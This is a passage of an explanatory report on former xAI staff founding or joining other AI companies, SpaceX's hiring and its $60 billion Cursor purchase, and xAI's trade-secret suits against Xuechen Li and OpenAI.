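Babuschkin started an investment firm when he left xAI in 2025. He returned to running a company in April 2026, when he incorporated River AI, and had raised $1.1 billion for it by August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*. The investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. River did not disclose its valuation.

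River helps businesses adapt open-weight models, of which TML's Inkling is one. One of its methods is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores much of what it knows in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, whose product the program adds to the original:

new grid = W + B × A

Suppose W is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which contains 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,000, together they contain 128,000. The customer trains less than 1% as many numbers and can store the result as a small add-on to the shared model.

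River also offers reinforcement learning. It says a complex run takes 15 to 20 minutes and costs two to four times less than closed alternatives. Customers pay for the text they process, so they don't have to rent chips that sit idle between runs.

This is close to what TML sells with Tinker, so a former xAI co-founder is now competing with one of the main employers of former xAI staff. Nvidia has invested in both companies. River's founding team includes other people from xAI and Tesla, according to Verdict. Verdict doesn't give their names or exit dates, but some may be among the 50 in the May count, since River was hiring its first employees as researchers were leaving xAI.

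Besides software, River is building hardware meant to keep a personal AI system physically close to its user. "AI should be open, freely available, and affordable," Babuschkin said at the time of the funding. An open approach also suits River commercially as a new company, because it can sell improvements to other organisations' models without first paying for a frontier pre-training run.

### Elorian and other small companies

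Dustin Tran, who had led post-training at xAI, became Chief Reasoning Architect at Elorian AI in June 2026. Elorian is a small lab that raised $55 million in its seed round. Meta's largest reported pay packages for a single researcher are several times that amount.

The sum also limits what Elorian can train. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, these three companies could rent as many chips as Colossus has, about 200,000, for the following times if they spent their money on nothing else:

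| Company | Known funding | Time on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Elorian AI | $55 million | Less than 6 days |
| Epochal | $100 million | About 10 days |
| River AI | $1.1 billion | About 115 days |

Neither Elorian nor Epochal could pay for a pre-training run like those xAI attempted. But Tran's speciality suits a small lab better than Kroiss's, because Tran can use much of what he learned at xAI on a modest budget. A pre-training specialist at a small company has to find cheaper experiments or a different problem, as Epochal's founders did.

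Vahid Kazemi, another former xAI employee who started a venture, complained that all the AI labs were building the same thing. He has a point about products. Musk measured Grok's coding tools against Claude Code and Codex, and a researcher who moves between frontier labs may well end up working on a very similar assistant. Kazemi's complaint implies that people must leave the big labs to do something different. Epochal is a good example of this. River is a weaker one, since TML was already selling a similar service when Babuschkin founded River.

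Former employees also founded Nuraline. Ying Sheng, another former xAI employee, is chief executive and co-founder of RadixArk. She helped start SGLang, free software for running language models efficiently. 量子位 reports that she publicly congratulated her former colleagues when Epochal launched.

### Small companies and unknown destinations

At least nine named former xAI staff have founded or joined small or new companies: Babuschkin, Zhang, Dai, Kroiss, Luan, Bocharoff, Sheng, Tran and Kazemi. Nobody has publicly identified any of the 18 or more people whom Meta and TML hired that spring. The May totals suggest that large numbers went to these two established employers, so the named cases alone are a poor basis for concluding that most people left for start-ups.

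The difference comes largely from publicity. Founders announce their companies and mention xAI because they need investors, customers and staff, while an engineer at Meta has little to gain from an announcement. The nine also left at different times, Babuschkin well before the merger, so they can't be added to the 18 to account for more of the 50 departures.

The destinations of most of the 50, about 30 people if the May minimums are exact, remain unknown. Even well-known people such as Juntang Zhuang, Haotian Liu and Ethan He are hard to trace. They may be taking their time, as Epochal's founders did when they waited eight months after leaving to announce their company. Other companies started by people who left in the spring of 2026 may not have been announced yet.

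## How SpaceX responded: new leaders, the Cursor purchase and trade-secret suits

Musk began hiring replacements while people were still leaving. His best-known recruits in March 2026 were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior leaders at Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming assistant. Woo and Wayt broke the news in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*. By 13 March, a day after co-founder Guodong Zhang said he had left, both had announced they were joining xAI, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026).

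### New leaders

Milich and Ginsberg came to fix Grok's coding tools, which Musk had just admitted were not competitive. He predicted that xAI could catch up by the middle of 2026, according to Claw Times, a minor website. Fortune (2026) considered the two hires key because the market for coding tools could grow a lot.

Claw Times also reports that Musk was personally reviewing applications the company had previously rejected. This makes some sense for a lab that needs to hire quickly, since the applicants had already wanted the job and a company that rejects thousands of people will reject some good ones. But a rejected applicant is unlikely to have directed a frontier training run, since xAI would probably have hired anyone who had. The number of people Musk found this way is not public.

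He filled other senior jobs with SpaceX's own staff. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive, took charge of the lab. In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from the company's satellite internet business, Starlink, took over the human data team, whose experts teach Grok their subjects. That job largely consists of recruiting hundreds of specialists, giving them useful tasks and checking their work, which a good manager from a satellite business could learn to do fairly quickly.

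Another advantage of managers from SpaceX is that Meta and Thinking Machines Lab (TML) have less reason to hire them away, since both companies were looking for people who build models. However, none of the four is publicly known for directing a large pre-training run, so they did not obviously replace Manuel Kroiss or Juntang Zhuang, who had led the pre-training team.

### Buying a whole company

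SpaceX then bought Cursor, the company that Milich and Ginsberg had left. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it, according to WTOP (2026). On 16 June, four days after its stock-market listing, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), which describes the aim as gaining ground on Anthropic and OpenAI.

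Technology companies sometimes buy a smaller company mainly for its staff, a deal known as an acquihire. Hiring the same people one at a time is slow. Each has to want to leave, some will stay because they like their colleagues, and the new employer has to replace the unvested shares of those who go. Buying the whole company brings in everyone at once, along with the code they wrote and their habits of working together.

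The buyer also needs a way to keep the start-up's employees. A common method is to convert their unvested shares into unvested shares of the buyer, which vest on the original schedule. Suppose an engineer has $1 million of start-up shares left to vest over 20 months. After the purchase, she receives $50,000 of the buyer's shares each month she stays and forfeits the rest if she leaves. Buyers often make founders earn part of their payment in the same way. An engineer who dislikes the new owner can still resign right after the purchase.

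MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX paid with about 389.29 million of its shares, which works out at $154 each. SpaceX's valuation at its listing implies it had roughly 13.1 billion shares, so Cursor's owners received the equivalent of about 3% of the company.

The listing made the Cursor purchase much easier. Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, points out that the rise in SpaceX's shares covered the price within a few hours of trading. A rise of about $4.60 a share was enough to add $60 billion to the company's value, and the shares gained almost $26 on the first day. "Paid for" is a bit generous, because the gain belonged to the shareholders, but the higher share price meant they gave up less of the company. At the $105.32 a share that SpaceX paid in its spring buybacks,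 the same purchase would have taken about 570 million shares.

### What the $60 billion bought

Most of the $60 billion was for Cursor's business, so dividing it by the number of people there would greatly overstate what SpaceX paid per engineer. Cursor had reportedly been in talks to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to The Free Press Journal, from investors who would have been buying a share of its future profits, not engineers to work on Grok. SpaceX emphasised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", meaning its customers, and Advisor Perspectives notes that few businesses had adopted the products of SpaceX's own AI lab.

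The $10 billion difference between the two valuations isn't the price of the team either. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and the $50 billion valuation was already based on its staff staying.

A better comparison starts with the cost of hiring people individually. Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers, sold about $7 million of his shares in the summer of 2025, after 17 months at the company, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit against him. At the high end, Meta's largest reported pay packages were worth $300 million over four years, though Meta disputes that figure. The table applies both amounts to a hypothetical group of 50 engineers.

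| Option | Cost | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 engineers at $7 million each | $350 million | 0.6% |
| 50 engineers at $300 million each | $15 billion | 25% |
| Partnership with Cursor | $10 billion | 17% |
| All of Cursor | $60 billion | 100% |

Li received the $7 million from selling shares, and he may have had others, so the figure probably understates the cost of hiring someone like him. Even so, if SpaceX had wanted only 50 strong engineers, it could have hired them for far less than $60 billion. It had already hired two of Cursor's leaders directly in March, but they could not bring the product or its customers with them.

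The partnership would have given the lab Cursor's help without the rest of the business. The other $50 billion bought ownership, including future profits and the certainty that no competitor could buy Cursor.

Cursor wrote that the deal would give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. Cursor announced no change in its leadership. It had bought a company called Graphite in December 2025, and another company, Firetiger, joined it the day before the SpaceX deal closed.

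### What an employee may take to a competitor

California law voids most non-compete clauses, which many employers elsewhere use to stop people who leave from working for a competitor for a year or so. xAI had its main office in Palo Alto, so it could do little to stop an engineer from resigning and starting at Meta a few days later. Cursor, based in San Francisco, had the same problem when xAI recruited Milich and Ginsberg.

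That leaves trade-secret law as the main restraint. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. A company can sue someone who acquires such information by improper means, or discloses or uses it without permission. The settings for a training run could qualify as a trade secret, but not the general understanding of how to train a large model that an engineer would gain at any frontier lab.

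The hard cases are in between. An engineer who moves to a competitor may remember that a certain mixture of data failed at full scale. She has copied nothing, but she could save her new employer weeks of work by advising against that mixture. xAI requires all employees to sign an agreement that covers "know-how" as well as documents and still applies after they leave, but a breach would be very hard to prove unless she wrote the advice down.

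Some US states let an employer argue that a former employee in a sufficiently similar new job will inevitably use its trade secrets. California rejects this argument, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. A California appeals court reasoned in 2002 that accepting it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Another held in 2010 that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An employer in California therefore has to show that someone took, disclosed or used a secret.

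### The suit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025 for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and violating a California law on computer access. It alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day he received the money from his last share sale. To hide this, he allegedly deleted logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. He resigned three days later, and on his last day signed a statement that he had returned everything.

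xAI says it discovered the upload on 11 August while reviewing security logs, and that Li admitted taking the files in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. These are one side's allegations. The companies also disagree about the timing of his next job. According to xAI, Li had accepted an offer from OpenAI before he resigned. OpenAI replied that it made the offer on 28 July, the day of his resignation, so on its account the copying came three days before any formal offer.

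Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to hand over his devices and accounts so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

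The ban affected Li much as a non-compete would, but it was based on the files rather than his skills and would end once the files were gone. A court would not have the same reason to intervene against an engineer who left with only memories.

OpenAI withdrew its offer. According to Beck Reed Riden, FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported his lawyer's worry that obeying parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. Lin ruled a week later that he had to answer xAI's lawyers but could refuse individual questions on those grounds. She scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for 2 December 2025. The case's current status is unclear.

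### The suit against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to get its secrets. The case eventually involved eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. OpenAI replied that before Fraiture started work there, he had deleted anything he downloaded. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) denied encouraging xAI's employees to leave improperly and said that it "lawfully seeks out talent".

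Lin dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026, three weeks after SpaceX bought xAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

xAI's earlier success against Li had weakened this second case. The restraining order kept him out of OpenAI, and because he never started work there, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. A company in that position has to choose between stopping a leak early and waiting until there is enough damage to sue over, and most would sensibly stop the leak.

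Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The revised complaint also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his previous work. Lin dismissed this complaint too on 15 June and did not allow xAI to revise it again. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

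That ruling matters to every lab that hires from a competitor, since interviews for research jobs are largely about past work. It may still be overturned, as xAI appealed on 13 July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To get the money, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

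Apple sued OpenAI that same month, alleging that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews. xAI's complaint lacked this kind of claim, that a senior person at OpenAI had asked for the secrets. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

### No known suit over Meta or Thinking Machines Lab

Both of xAI's known suits over departing staff concern people who left in 2025, and the only competitor it sued was OpenAI. No suit over the 2026 moves to Meta or TML is publicly known. Some disputes may have stayed private, because companies often settle such matters by letter. xAI negotiated with Li for several days before going to court.

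The absence of a suit fits the law as Lin applied it, though it doesn't show that nobody took anything. SpaceX would need evidence that Meta or TML did more than hire at least 18 people in a few months. It would also have a weak argument against Meta for recruiting anyone the lab had dismissed.

Proving that a competitor used a secret may be harder still. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, timing helped persuade the court. A new company demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee left its competitor, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. Beck Reed Riden doubts that timing will be as persuasive for AI models, which improve all the time for many reasons. For example, Meta's Muse models improved after former xAI staff arrived, but they would probably have improved anyway.

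### Did the lab give up on leading models?

The lab's behaviour since May can look like a retreat. By July it was renting chips to Anthropic and Google for $26 billion a year, according to Kan and colleagues. That is about eight times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. The rentals are also odd for a frontier lab, because the chips help Anthropic train and run models that compete with Grok.

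Renting out chips could still help cover the AI business's losses, and leaving them idle until the lab had rebuilt its pre-training team would have been a waste. How much capacity the lab kept for itself matters more, and we can't tell that from the rental income alone.

The lab dismissed about 60 people from Grok Imagine in November. This is clearer evidence, but it shows only that the lab stopped competing seriously in video, one of the four areas of work Musk had named in February, at least for now. That could equally be a way to concentrate on language and coding, where it made its largest purchase.

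SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the strongest evidence against a general retreat. The two companies began working together in April specifically to speed up model training, and Cursor expects to use SpaceX's chips to build "stronger models". SpaceX would have little need for this if it had given up. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a programming assistant can run on any company's models, so SpaceX could own a profitable one without having a leading model of its own.

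The lab has also kept releasing models. Its first joint model with Cursor was due in July, and Grok 4.6 followed in the week the purchase closed. Cursor called Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two companies could build together, but The Next Web noted that the announcement contained no figures. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of whether Grok had caught up with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the July model was meant to rival.

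In August 2025 xAI described Grok 4 as its newest release and possibly the most advanced AI system in the world. A year later the lab had reached 4.6, which sounds more like a series of improvements than a new generation. The name is only weak evidence, though, because companies can number their models however they like. Much of the recent progress in coding has come from post-training, which is also where Cursor's users could help most. They accept or reject the model's suggestions all day, and each decision provides a little evidence about which code was good.

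A stronger test would be a new base model that the lab pre-trained after Kroiss and Zhuang left. It is unclear whether Grok 4.6 is such a model.
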